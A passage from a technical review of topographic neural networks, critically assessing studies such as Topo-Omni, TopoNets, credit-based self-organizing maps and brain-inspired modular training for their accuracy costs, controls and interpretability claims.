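Chance is 50 per cent, so most of the visual preferences are slight. The study's very small $p$-values do not contradict this, because they come from tests that treat several hundred units as independent, even though training made neighbouring units similar.

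The contrast between false beliefs and false photographs tests for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. Both kinds of question need similar logic, but one concerns a person's outdated belief and the other an outdated photograph. In a comparison of clustering, no theory-of-mind units met the 0.001 significance threshold used for every other category, so the researchers had to relax it to 0.05. The claim that Topo-Omni has a theory-of-mind network like the human one therefore rests on a weak preference.

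The vision part also developed smooth maps of position in the visual field, and the sound part developed a locally smooth map of pitch. These maps lack the large-scale order of the brain's maps. The visual map has no clear pinwheels, and the pitch map does not run from low to high across the sheet.

### Selective units without the spatial loss

The most useful part of the study is its control, the same Qwen model fine-tuned on the same videos and descriptions without the spatial loss. The control had about as many selective units as Topo-Omni, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered over the sheet. Topo-Omni had a higher island Moran's $I$ for every contrast, by a large margin for vision and sound and a much smaller one for language, arithmetic and theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the smaller differences to the training data, since they trained the sheet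 on video but tested these three abilities with text.

For human voices, the researchers compared both models with brain scans of 218 people. Topo-Omni's clustering did not differ significantly from the brain's, while the control's was significantly lower. The degrees of freedom in these tests imply that the voice-selective units formed 79 islands in Topo-Omni and 418 in the control. The difference between the models is stronger evidence than the match with the brain, because the researchers blurred both the scans and the model maps, and the amount of blurring affects the score.

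The spatial loss made little difference to what the selective units respond to. The researchers correlated the responses of several brain areas to ten kinds of stimulus with those of the corresponding units. The average rank correlation was 0.51 for Topo-Omni and 0.49 for the control. Selectivity for faces or voices therefore comes from the pretrained model, and the spatial loss mainly determines where on the sheet it appears. This agrees with the scattered face units found in an ordinary AlexNet, but the evidence here is better because Topo-Omni and the control started from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data.

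The result may not hold for models that learn with a layout from the beginning. Topo-Omni's training was short and kept its answers close to the original model's, so it had little opportunity to learn different features. But in vision networks trained from scratch, a spatial loss also reduced the dimensionality of the responses, and in All-TNNs it changed which objects the network recognised at which locations in the image.

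The same reasoning applies to the study's claim that topography did not measurably worsen the model. On OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly, the control 43.7 per cent and the original model 43.4 per cent. Its predictions of brain activity differed significantly from the control's in only one of 12 visual areas, and by a trivial amount. But an invertible projection doesn't alter the model's answers, and a weighted mixture of sheet units is also a weighted mixture of the original ones. If most of the reorganisation took place in the projection, the scores should be nearly equal. Freezing the Qwen model and training only the projections would show how much of the layout can be produced without changing the model.

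### Driving and suppressing regions

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether the selective units affect what the model reports. For each category, they calculated

$$v_c = \bar{a}_c - \bar{a}_{\text{other}}$$

where $\bar{a}_c$ is the units' average activity for the category and $\bar{a}_{\text{other}}$ their average for all the others. Adding a multiple of $v_c$ to chosen units drives them toward the category, and subtracting it suppresses them.

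Activating 15 per cent of the face-selective units made the model classify nearly every stimulus as a face. Activating body-, scene- or object-selective units in the same way had a much weaker effect. Suppressing the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the model's vision component reduced face identification almost to zero and left identification of the other categories largely intact. Suppressing the body, scene or object units lowered face identification only a little.

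These results show that the face units affect the model's answers, but AlKhamissi and colleagues make the stronger claim that the units are necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces. Subtracting $v_c$ pushes the units away from their usual response to faces, possibly beyond neutral, whereas a lesion would only switch them off. This could disrupt later layers even if those layers could work without the units. Setting the units to their average activity would be a fairer test of necessity.

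The interventions also provide little evidence about topography, because the researchers chose units by selectivity, not position. They acknowledge that the same method works in models without a layout, and they did not report results from using it on their control. A layout should matter when an intervention affects everything within a certain distance, as an electric current does in the brain. Disturbing every unit in a disc of the sheet, selective or not, and repeating this in the control would test that directly, much as Schrimpf and colleagues' simulations of brain stimulation did for TDANNs.

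### New areas in the human brain?

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used Topo-Omni to look for specialised areas that nobody had described. They divided short films into two-second segments, grouped segments with similar content, and kept the groups that activated the model's sheet most distinctively. Scans of 83 people watching the same films showed stronger responses to two of these groups, animals and natural landscapes, mainly in the right prefrontal cortex.

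The layout contributed little to this search. The similarity measure came from a different model, which has no spatial layout, and each group's score was the median over all units, regardless of their position. The human result may also have a simpler explanation. All the animal segments came from one nature film and all the landscape segments from one film about mountain biking, so the brain may have responded to the films' music, pace or excitement. Scanning people while they watch animals and landscapes in many different films would separate these possibilities.

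## What does topography cost in accuracy, and what does it bring?

A spatial penalty gives training a second goal, and the best compromise is usually not the best solution to the task. Suppose two neighbouring units have one weight each, $w_1$ and $w_2$, and the training data favour the values $t_1$ and $t_2$. With a smoothness loss of strength $\alpha$, training minimises

$$(w_1-t_1)^2 + (w_2-t_2)^2 + \alpha\,(w_1-w_2)^2$$

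At the minimum, the smoothness loss leaves the average of the two weights unchanged but divides their difference by $1+2\alpha$. If the task needs weights of 1 and −1, an $\alpha$ of 0.5 shrinks them to 0.5 and −0.5. Neither unit then computes what the task needs, and the two are more alike. A layer of such pairs gives the next layer fewer independent features.

The same pull can help when the training data are misleading. Suppose both weights should be 0.5, but training on a small, noisy set of images gives 0.8 and 0.2. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 moves them to 0.65 and 0.35, which halves each error. This effect, called regularisation, improves accuracy if the differences between neighbours are mostly noise, but reduces it if the task depends on them.

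This argument doesn't require a grid, since a penalty that made randomly paired units alike would have the same effect. Similarity between units isn't always useful; Truong and Hasson cite several studies in which training units to be less correlated improved accuracy.

### TopoNets

In *TopoNets*, Deb, Deb and Murty (2025) tried to add topography to standard networks while losing as little accuracy as possible. They arrange each layer's units on a grid as close to square as possible and apply a smoothness loss, TopoLoss, to the weights. In a convolutional layer, each grid position holds one feature detector along with all its copies across the image, so 64 detectors fill an 8 by 8 grid. The network therefore keeps weight sharing, which the All-TNN gives up.

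The weights from one input to all the units form a map on this sheet, $C_i$. TopoLoss blurs the map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again. It then compares the original with the blurred version, $C_i'$:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \tau\,L_{\text{topo}}, \qquad L_{\text{topo}} = -\,\text{average of } \cos(C_i,\,C_i')$$

The average is over all the maps. The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when blurring leaves the pattern unchanged, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the loss.

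For example, suppose six units in a row have the weights 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, and the blur replaces each group of three with its average. The blur leaves the row unchanged, so the cosine similarity is 1 and the loss is −1. If the weights alternate as 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, the averages are 1/3 and −1/3, the cosine similarity is 1/3, and the loss is −0.33. Changing the alternating pattern to the grouped one lowers the total loss by 0.67 when $\tau$ is 1 and by 33 when $\tau$ is 50. A network that guesses among 1,000 classes has a task loss of only about 6.9, so the smoothness term can dominate early training at the highest setting.

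Deb and colleagues compare the blur to synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain removes connections. But TopoLoss removes no connections, and it doesn't favour smaller weights as a wiring cost does, because cosine similarity ignores scale.

In a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with category labels, TopoLoss lowered accuracy by 3 per cent when applied in eight places, as in the TDANN, and by 7 per cent when applied to all 19 convolutional layers in the network's main blocks. These figures are probably percentage points, because the TopoLoss paper puts the TDANN's loss in accuracy at 5 or 6 per cent, close to the 4.6 points that Margalit and colleagues reported. With $\tau$ at 50, the drop was 25 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the lateral-blending network of Qian and colleagues.

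A ResNet-50 trained with TopoLoss at $\tau = 1$ was about as accurate as an ordinary ResNet-18. A ResNet-50 is normally several points more accurate than a ResNet-18, so TopoLoss seems to have cancelled most of the benefit of the larger network, though Deb and colleagues present the result as a success. They also trained a vision transformer with TopoLoss, but did not report a matched version without it.

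TopoLoss reduced performance less in language models. On the grammar test BLiMP, GPT-Neo-125M performed about as well with it as without it, and NanoGPT, a model of similar size, did slightly worse with it. Deb and colleagues mention a "performance overhead" of 1 to 2 per cent in preliminary tests. If they mean accuracy, that figure is lower than the loss in their own ResNet-18s.

### Do TopoNets need fewer dimensions and weights?

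A spatial loss tends to lower both accuracy and effective dimensionality, the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies. The lower dimensionality could therefore result from poorer learning instead of topography. To test this, Deb and colleagues compared networks with different values of $\tau$. Dimensionality correlated at −0.85 with smoothness and 0.64 with accuracy in the vision networks, and at −0.96 and 0.37 in the language models. Only the correlations with smoothness were statistically significant, so the researchers concluded that topography explains the reduction.

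The language results support this conclusion, but the vision results are less clear. The $p$-values imply that the analysis included only nine vision networks, too few to distinguish a correlation of strength 0.85 from one of 0.64. Deb and colleagues report that the two correlations differ significantly, but a test that keeps their opposite signs could find a difference even if they were equally strong. Raising $\tau$ also makes a network both smoother and less accurate, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

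To test whether the networks could lose weights without losing performance, they then set the smallest weights to zero. Performance fell less in TopoNets than in ordinary networks, for both ResNets and GPT-Neo. Zeroing weights makes a network smaller only if the software can skip the zeros, so they also shrank the sheets themselves by merging several neighbouring units into one and copying that unit's response to all the old positions.

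Removing 80 per cent of the weights in GPT-Neo's topographic layers shrank the whole model by 19 per cent, from 125.6 million to 102.3 million weights. At high $\tau$, performance barely changed. The same procedure reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks to zero.

Neighbouring units in an ordinary network are unrelated, so merging them is bound to damage it. But researchers could first sort the units by similarity without changing the network's output, as the reordering argument shows. A fairer baseline would be a sorted network with similar units merged, or a 102-million-weight model trained from the start. Without such a comparison, the result shows that TopoLoss makes a particular kind of compression possible, but not that it gives the best small model.

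On Brain-Score, a set of tests of how well models predict neural recordings, a TopoNet based on ResNet-18 beat the TDANN, another topographic model, in all four visual areas. Judging whether topography makes TopoNets more brain-like also requires comparing them with an ordinary, non-topographic network.

| Network | V1 | V2 | V4 | IT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 0.691 | 0.304 | 0.235 | 0.595 |
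| TopoNet ($\tau = 10$) | 0.712 | 0.304 | 0.292 | 0.572 |
| TDANN | 0.693 | 0.178 | 0.279 | 0.426 |

The ordinary ResNet-18 also did much better than the TDANN in V2 and IT, so most of the TopoNet's advantage there probably comes from training with labels. Topography may have helped in V4 but not in IT. The two V2 scores of 0.304 match to four decimal places, possibly because of a copying error.

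TopoNets also developed category maps in which face and body selectivity occurred in the same places and scene selectivity elsewhere. In GPT-Neo, units clustered by how many words they combined. Deb and colleagues measured this number by swapping words and observing how quickly the effect on a unit faded with distance from the swapped word. Ordinary language models already contain units that combine few words and units that combine many, so TopoLoss mainly determines where these units are.

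### Choosing which unit the others should copy

Dehghani, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Credit-Based Self Organizing Maps*, argue that accuracy falls because the changes that create the map conflict with the changes that improve the task. They adapted the self-organizing map to a ResNet-18. After each ordinary training step, the algorithm chooses one detector in each layer as the winner, $c$, and moves every other detector toward it:

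$$w_j \leftarrow w_j + \eta\, e^{-d_{jc}^2/2s^2}\,(w_c - w_j)$$

This is the standard self-organizing map rule with the winner's weights $w_c$ in place of the input. In an early layer with 64 detectors on an 8 by 8 sheet, the neighbourhood width $s$ starts at 8 and the step size $\eta$ at 0.08. At these values, a detector beside the winner moves 7.9 per cent of the way toward it. If the winner is in one corner of the sheet, the detector in the opposite corner still moves 3.7 per cent. Both $s$ and $\eta$ shrink during training, so the winner's influence becomes weaker and more local. The choice of winner is therefore very important early in training.

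The usual rule selects the most active detector, which favours patterns common in photographs even if they are not useful. In the first layer, this rule produced mostly detectors for blobs of colour. The credit-based rule selects the detector with the largest gradient, meaning the one whose weights most affect the task loss when changed slightly. It produced mostly detectors for edges at different angles.

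Dehghani and colleagues also measured how the map's updates affected the task loss. The updates consistently worked against the task with the activity rule, and the conflict was smaller with the credit rule. However, a detector with a large gradient may have poor weights that need a large correction, and copying its weights would then spread the error.

Compared with an ordinary ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet fell by 11 per cent with the credit rule, 27 per cent with the activity rule and 26 per cent for the TDANN. The TDANN figure is about five times the one Deb and colleagues gave, because the control was different. A ResNet-18 trained with labels normally reaches about 70 per cent, so a drop of 26 points leaves 44 per cent, which matches the 43.9 per cent that Margalit and colleagues reported for the TDANN. Their self-supervised control, which had no spatial loss, reached only 48.5 per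 cent. Training without labels therefore accounts for about 21 of the 26 points, and the spatial loss for fewer than 5.

The ordinary ResNet-18 is a proper control for the credit-based map because both networks learned from labels. If the map's 11 per cent drop in accuracy is also in percentage points, it is larger than TopoLoss's drop at moderate strength. But the two studies may have produced different amounts of topography, so a fair ranking would compare the methods' accuracy at the same smoothness.

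### Does similarity make a network more robust?

Truong and Hasson's *Beyond topography* (July 2026) extends the 2025 study that introduced their two local smoothness losses, one on weights and one on responses. They applied the losses only to the layer before the classifier. For handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10), they trained ten networks at each of six loss strengths, plus ten controls without a spatial loss.

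The weakest weight loss and the three weakest response losses slightly improved accuracy on the digits. On the photographs, topographic networks were often less accurate than the controls, especially with a strong weight loss. The largest drop in the published study was about 2 points. In the earlier preprint, Truong and Hasson reported accuracies of 78 per cent for the controls, 77 to 78 per cent with the response loss and 74 to 77 per cent with the weight loss.

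They also fine-tuned a ResNet-34 with a 256-unit topographic layer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. In the table, training time is the number of passes through the images before validation loss reached its minimum. The last two columns give the effective dimensionality before and after rescaling each image's responses to the same overall size.

| Loss and strength | Accuracy | Training time | Dimensionality | After rescaling |
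|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 27.6 | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| Responses, 0.3 | 88.9% | 33.6 | 1.03 | 49.2 |
| Responses, 1.0 | 89.0% | 39.4 | 1.01 | 44.3 |
| Weights, 0.3 | 89.3% | 38.8 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Weights, 1.0 | 89.3% | 42.8 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

Accuracy was almost the same in all conditions, but the topographic networks needed 22 to 55 per cent more training. The similar accuracy is weak evidence about networks that learn with a layout from the start, because this ResNet-34 had already learned to classify all of ImageNet, including these 100 classes.

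The dimensionality results show how the response loss can be low without producing much of a map. Nearly all the units became strongly correlated, including distant ones, because they shared a signal that made the whole layer more active for some images than for others. This signal dominated the variation and reduced dimensionality to about 1, but the other differences between images remained. Rescaling removed the signal and brought dimensionality close to that of the controls. With the weight loss, rescaling made almost no difference, so those networks really had fewer independent features. Low dimensionality in another topographic model could therefore come from either a shared signal or fewer independent features.

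Truong and Hasson tested robustness by adding random noise to the weights between the topographic layer and the classifier. Networks trained with the weight loss lost less accuracy than the controls or those trained with the response loss. This may partly be an effect of scale. In these networks, halving every unit's incoming weights and bias while doubling its outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged, but it halves the weight loss because that loss uses Euclidean distance. Training may therefore favour large outgoing weights, which are less affected by noise of a fixed size. Scaling the noise to the size of each network's outgoing weights would remove this advantage.

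The networks also received images with three kinds of noise. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, those with the response loss tended to lose the least accuracy. In the preprint, networks with the weight loss had generally done better, so the ranking is uncertain. Topographic networks also had more chances to come first, because the comparison used the best of six strengths for each loss but only one group of controls. If all 13 groups had been equally robust, the controls would have come first in only about one of 13 comparisons.

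This problem is smaller in the ResNet-34 experiment because it used only two strengths for each loss. Topographic networks did better than the controls with white noise, pink noise (which has more large-scale variation) and a mask over the centre of the image. When random pixels turned black or white, the controls did best at four of the five noise levels. Topographic networks were also better at resisting adversarial attacks, in which an attacker slightly changes an image to cause a mistake or creates an artificial image that the network confidently misclassifies.

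Topographic training also changes which features a network learns, as well as how they are arranged, and the effect depends on the images. On both small datasets, fewer units preferred the centre of the image with the topographic losses. On the digits, more units responded to patterns with fourfold symmetry and fewer to a single orientation, while on the photographs the reverse happened.

Topography also depends on the task loss. In *Similar Accuracy but Different Topographies under Cross-Entropy and Contrastive Learning*, Sander and Hasson (2026) found that the two training objectives produced different maps on CIFAR-10 at similar accuracy, so we cannot infer a network's layout from its accuracy alone.

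### The costs side by side

The table compares each model with the closest available control. Scores are percentages or out of 100, and a dash means only the difference is available.

| Model | Test | Control | Score without spatial term | Score with spatial term | Claimed benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopoNet, 8 places | ImageNet | ResNet-18 with labels | – | 3 points lower | Easier pruning, fewer dimensions |
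| TopoNet, 19 layers | ImageNet | ResNet-18 with labels | – | 7 points lower | As above |
| TopoNet, GPT-Neo | BLiMP | Same model | – | About equal | Fewer weights |
| Credit-based map | ImageNet | ResNet-18 with labels | – | 11 points lower | Closer match to the brain |
| TDANN | ImageNet | Self-supervised ResNet-18 | 48.5 | 43.9 | Maps in early and late visual areas |
| All-TNN, $\alpha = 10$ | Ecoset | Locally connected network | 36.9 | 36.0 | Lower energy use, more human-like behaviour |
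| Response loss | CIFAR-10 | Same network | 78 | 77–78 | Robustness to noisy images |
| Weight loss | CIFAR-10 | Same network | 78 | 74–77 | Robustness to noisy weights |
| Weight loss, ResNet-34 | ImageNet-100 | Same network | 89.2 | 89.3 | Robustness to noisy weights and most image noise |
| Topoformer | GLUE | Transformer with one head | 76.9 | 75.3 | Maps of sentence meaning |
| TopoLM | BLiMP | Same model | 76 | 71 | Clusters for verbs and nouns |
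| Topo-Omni | OmniBench | Same model, fine-tuned | 43.7 | 43.8 | Clusters for several senses and language |
| bioRNN | Memory task | Masked network | 74.3 | 75.9 | Faster learning, closer match to fMRI |

The spatial term usually lowers accuracy by 0 to 7 points at moderate strength, with the credit-based map as the main exception. These differences are not directly comparable because a point means something different on each test. The table also cannot show which method gives the most benefit for the accuracy lost, since few of the studies measured the same benefit.

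Changes made together with the spatial term can reduce accuracy more than the term itself does. For the All-TNN at $\alpha = 10$, removing weight sharing lowered accuracy about seven times as much as the smoothness loss did. In the networks of Beyh and colleagues, the whole drop in accuracy came from restricting which units handled input and output. The Topoformer's drop comes entirely from its architecture, because it gets its layout from local connections instead of a penalty.

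### How far the results scale

The largest image collection used to train these networks from scratch is ecoset, with 1.5 million photographs, compared with ImageNet's 1.2 million. For language, TopoLM and the NanoGPT versions of TopoNets were each trained on 10 billion tokens, and NanoGPT has about 125 million weights. Topo-Omni is larger, but AlKhamissi and colleagues added its sheet to a model that had already finished its main training.

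Deb and colleagues expect no difficulty applying TopoLoss to larger models. Their evidence is limited to NanoGPT, where the drop in BLiMP accuracy did not appear to grow as they increased the training text from 1 to 10 billion tokens. They kept the model size fixed in that experiment. BLiMP also tests grammar, so the drop could be different for reasoning or factual knowledge.

Topography could reduce accuracy less or more in larger models. If a large model has many spare units, making neighbours alike may waste little capacity. But if it uses each unit for several features to represent more features than it has units, redundancy between neighbours could take away capacity it needs. Training models of several sizes on the same data, each with and without the spatial term, would show which effect is stronger.

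## Can a wiring cost make a small network readable by eye?

A layout may also help people understand a network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and activations to try to work out how it computes its answers. This is easier if the network divides into parts that they can study separately. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, used a wiring cost to produce such parts. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), penalises long connections and rearranges the units during training, so that a drawing of the finished network should show its parts.

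### Shortening wires by swapping units

The units of each layer lie in a row of width $A$, and successive rows are a distance $y_*$ apart. A connection between units at positions $x_j$ and $x_k$ has the length

$$d_{jk} = |x_j - x_k| + y_*$$

The training loss is the task loss plus the wiring cost, which is scaled by $\lambda$ and omits the communicability factor used in seRNNs. There is a similar small penalty on each unit's constant. In the experiments on formulas, $A$ is 2 and $y_*$ is 0.1, so a connection straight up to the next row has length 0.1, and one that also spans the full width of the row has length 2.1. When $A$ is zero, all connections have the same length, so the penalty is an ordinary L1 penalty.

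Gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps, can leave units in poor positions. Suppose a network must copy two independent inputs, P and Q, to two outputs. P and its output are at position 0, Q and its output are at position 1, and there is a hidden unit at each position. By chance, the hidden unit at 0 carries Q and the one at 1 carries P. If all weights are 1, each of the four connections has length 1.1, and the wiring cost is 4.4. Swapping the hidden units would shorten each connection to 0.1 and reduce the wiring cost to 0.4.

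Rearranging the network in small steps would require each hidden unit to change gradually from carrying one input to carrying the other. If the units only sum their weighted inputs, then at some point both must carry the same mixture, such as 0.5P + 0.5Q, or one must carry nothing, and the network can't reproduce P and Q separately. If both inputs have a variance of 1, the mean squared error at that point is at least 0.5, whereas the full rearrangement reduces the wiring penalty by only 0.04 when $\lambda$ is 0.01. The task loss therefore keeps each unit carrying its original input. Spare units could carry the inputs during the change, but the penalty holds their weights near zero until they contribute to the output.

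BIMT avoids the problem by swapping the two hidden units along with all their weights. This leaves the outputs unchanged, by the reordering argument. Every 200 training steps, the algorithm ranks the units in each layer by the total size of their incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the top units (six per layer for the formulas), it makes the swap within the layer that shortens the wiring most, if any does. It can also move inputs and outputs.

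Liu and colleagues tested the L1 penalty, the distance term and swapping in different combinations on a network that had to compute $x_1x_4 + x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_4 - x_2x_3$. With the L1 penalty alone, the drawing was sparse but tangled. Adding the distance term or swapping made it tidier, and adding both produced two clear parallel parts. When the researchers then deleted the smallest weights, networks with the distance term performed equally well with and without swapping. Swapping thus seems to have improved the drawing more than it simplified the network.

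Sorting the units once, after training, would take less computation, but it can only show divisions that the weights already have. *KAN 2.0* (2024) does this with the same kind of swap. On a task where each output depends on only some of the inputs, sorting showed the modules of an ordinary network. On a task that takes a majority vote among several majority votes, the ordinary network's overall structure remained unclear even after sorting.

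### A formula that splits in two

The clearest result comes from a network with four inputs and two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

The researchers sampled each input independently and at random between −1 and 1. A connection that brings $x_1$ into the computation of $y_1$ can't improve the answers to new examples, because $x_1$ contains no information about $y_1$. The connection still adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it. After training, the drawing showed two subnetworks with no visible link between them, one leading from $x_2$ and $x_4$ to $y_1$ and the other from $x_1$ and $x_3$ to $y_2$.

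So few weights remained that Liu and colleagues could write down how the network approximates each function. For the square, they found

$$x^2 \approx -1.33x + 1.84\,\sigma(1.53x), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{u}{1+e^{-u}}$$

This works because $\sigma(u)$ is close to $u/2 + u^2/4$ when $u$ is small. The second term of the approximation is therefore roughly $1.41x + 1.08x^2$, and subtracting $1.33x$ leaves mostly the square term. The approximation gives 0.98 at $x = 1$ and 0.83 at $x = -1$, so it is good but slightly asymmetric.

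The drawing shows that $y_1$ depends only on $x_2$ and $x_4$, but a reader needs the weights and some algebra to learn that the network squares $x_2$. Similarly, the subnetwork for $(x_1+x_3)^3$ might look much the same if the exponent were 5.

### What became visible in the other tasks

The table gives results from the published version of *Seeing Is Believing*, averaged over five random starts. The first three numeric columns show test loss (lower is better) or accuracy, and the last two show modularity.

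| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT | $Q$, L1 | $Q$, BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with independent parts (loss) | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Formula with shared parts (loss) | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Nested formula (loss) | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two moons (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Modular addition (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.44 | 0.54 |
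| Permutations (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Slope from one example (loss) | 0.000078 | 0.000072 | 0.00018 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Handwritten digits (accuracy) | 98.5% | 98.4% | 98.2% | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Liu and colleagues call the drop in performance modest. That is fair for the accuracies, but on the nested formula the loss is about eleven times that of the network without a penalty. The typical error on that formula is still only about 0.04, on values up to 2.8. BIMT has the highest $Q$ on every task, but the L1 penalty alone produces most of the increase for the three formulas and for modular addition.

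**Formulas.** The formula with shared parts has the outputs $x_1^2$, $x_1^2 + x_2^2$ and $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + x_3^2$. One layer of the trained network had just three active units, one for each square. The nested formula is the distance $\sqrt{(x_1-x_2)^2 + (x_3-x_4)^2}$, and its network passed everything through a single unit in a late layer. That unit's activation closely followed the quantity under the root. The drawing of the network can't establish this, because it would show the same bottleneck if the unit carried the finished distance. Liu and colleagues' plot of the output against the unit's activation is much better evidence, because it shows a square-root curve.

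The two-moons network sorts points into two interlocking crescents. It ended with six useful hidden units, and removing any one of the remaining weights caused errors. Late in training, the connections to one of the two outputs disappeared. The network could still recognise both classes because its answer depends only on the difference between the outputs. One output can stay constant while the other varies with the input, which saves wire. Someone looking at the drawing might wrongly conclude that the network had stopped recognising one of the classes.

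The modular addition task is to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 59. The drawing of the network looks like a tree with three roots. Each root is a group of units that receives the input numbers. In two of these groups, the activations for the 59 numbers form a circle. Earlier studies had found such circles in ordinary networks only after further processing.

Liu and colleagues compare the three groups to voters in a majority vote that corrects errors. Their lesion results do not fit this well, because a majority of three should survive the loss of one voter, but removing one group lowered accuracy from 100 per cent to between 15 and 34 per cent. It seems more likely that each group scores every possible answer, and only the sum of the scores singles out the correct one. If the score is the cosine of the angle between an answer and the correct one, then on a clock face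 with 59 positions, an answer that is off by one would score only 0.6 per cent below the correct answer, so one group alone couldn't reliably separate the two.

The network combines any two of the 24 reorderings, or permutations, of four objects. Only nine of the units representing each reordering stayed active. Group theory can represent the reorderings as 3 by 3 tables, which have nine entries, and Liu and colleagues present the match as exact agreement with theory. However, an appendix to the preprint shows that the nine activations are not weighted sums of the nine entries. The best fit left 56 per cent of their squared size unexplained. One of the nine units is 1 for even reorderings and −1 for odd ones, which no weighted sum of the entries can produce. The nine active units can be counted in the drawing, but the count suggests the wrong explanation.

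**Slope from one example.** A two-layer transformer was given one pair of numbers, $x_1$ and $wx_1$, and had to multiply a new number by the same $w$. The drawing showed which units were active, but none of them encoded $w$ alone. The researchers plotted the units' activations and found that pairs of units encoded $w$ non-linearly.

The drawing of the network trained on handwritten digits was the hardest to read. It showed that the network did not use the pixels at the edges, which are always blank, and that the outputs for 1 and 7 had moved next to each other. But 38 first-layer units still had large weights, and the network had no separate part for each digit. Most weights in the middle layer were negative and most in the last layer were positive. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network detects which patterns are missing from an image, but say they are unsure why this happens.

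The drawings also vary from one network to another. In the modular addition task, adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights considerably changed the connections near the output. The groups stayed mostly in the same places, and other random starts also gave tree-like drawings, so the broad outline is more reliable than the details.

### Many tasks on one recurrent sheet

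Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Growing Brains*, applied BIMT to a recurrent network of 400 units on a 20 by 20 grid. The network learned 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. These tasks draw on a common set of simpler computations, so one group of units could serve several tasks.

To find functional clusters, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied within each task and grouped units with similar profiles. About 100 units varied enough to matter. They then used two measures of how close the members of a cluster were on the grid:

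- the share of isolated units, meaning those with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours
- the average size of the clusters on the grid

Both are lower when units with the same function lie together. For comparison, the researchers shuffled the important units 10,000 times. With BIMT, both values were far below those of the shuffled networks. With an L1 penalty or no penalty, they fell within the shuffled range.

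Like the controls for the seRNNs, the L1 networks were bound to fail this test because their penalty ignores position. A more demanding control would sort the L1 network's units after training, using the same swaps. If its functional clusters then also gathered on the grid, BIMT would have improved the display without making the network more modular. The BIMT result is still informative because BIMT's penalty contains no term for function, so units that took part in the same tasks ended up close together only because of how they were connected.

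Liu, Khona and colleagues also compared how many errors the networks made at each level of sparsity. On the grid, BIMT made fewer errors than L1, whether they measured sparsity by the number of active units or by total wire length. BIMT penalises wire length, so its advantage on that measure is unsurprising, and the number of active units is the fairer test. When they arranged the units in a single line, BIMT only matched L1.

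Another doubt is that a network can solve all 20 tasks with units connected only to themselves, in which case the distances between units would not matter. A repeat of the experiment therefore used 84 tasks that need connections between units, with the line layout. Functional clusters again formed in compact stretches, and the balance of errors and sparsity was again about the same as with L1. This supports the claim that a wiring cost can organise a network by function with little loss in that balance, but not that it gives a general advantage in performance.

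### Modules that need no wiring cost

A network can have functional modules even if its units have no positions. In *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks*, Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues (2023) trained recurrent networks without a wiring cost. One task was to decide which of two noisy signals had the higher average. The researchers correlated the activity of every pair of units, treated the correlations as connections, and looked for the division of the units that gave the highest modularity.

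They found four modules. Two of them tracked the accumulated difference between the signals. As that difference grew in favor of the first signal, activity rose in the first module and fell in the second. When the researchers cut the first module's connections to the output, accuracy fell to nearly zero on trials where the first signal was higher and did not change on the others. Cutting the second module's connections had the opposite effect, so each of these two modules supplied the evidence for one of the two answers.

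The modules also existed before training, when the weights were random, because they came from the input connections. If two units add up the same two independent inputs, one with weights of 1 and 1 and the other with weights of 1 and 0.5, their activities have a correlation of 0.95. Reversing the signs of the second unit's weights makes the correlation −0.95, which would put the units in different modules. A modular pattern of activity therefore doesn't by itself show that a network has learned anything. Training changed what the modules represented, and the lesions showed that the network used them.

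*Modular boundaries in recurrent neural networks*, a revised version of the study from October 2024, repeated the main analysis on 100 more networks and found similar average results. It also describes a network trained on two tasks, in which units changed modules depending on the task. The changes were so consistent that the current task could be identified from the division into modules alone. *Growing Brains* cites this instability as a reason to want modules in the connections as well, since these remain when the input changes.

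A network's wiring can also be modular without its modules having distinct functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman tested whether dividing a network's connections into modules guarantees that each module specialises in a different function. They found that in general it does so only when the division is extreme. Two well-separated clusters in a drawing of a network may therefore each perform a mix of functions.

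Modular connections can also arise without a wiring cost. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that ordinary training tends to miss modular solutions even when the task is modular. Adding noise that grew with each unit's activity led networks to these solutions, while noise of constant size did not.

### What can a reader predict from the drawing?

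One test of understanding is whether someone can predict what a network will do after a change. The strongest prediction a drawing allows is that a change will have no effect on a given output. If no path leads from $x_1$ to $y_1$, changing $x_1$ can't change $y_1$, whatever the units compute. A reader can use this to check, for instance, that a decision does not depend on a certain input.

Even this prediction needs a check, because some connections may be too faint to see in the drawing. Liu and colleagues draw each weight as a line whose thickness is proportional to the weight's size relative to the largest in the layer, so the smallest weights are invisible. A hundred invisible weights, each 1 per cent of the largest, could together have as much effect as the largest. Setting all the invisible weights to zero and measuring the accuracy again would show whether they matter.

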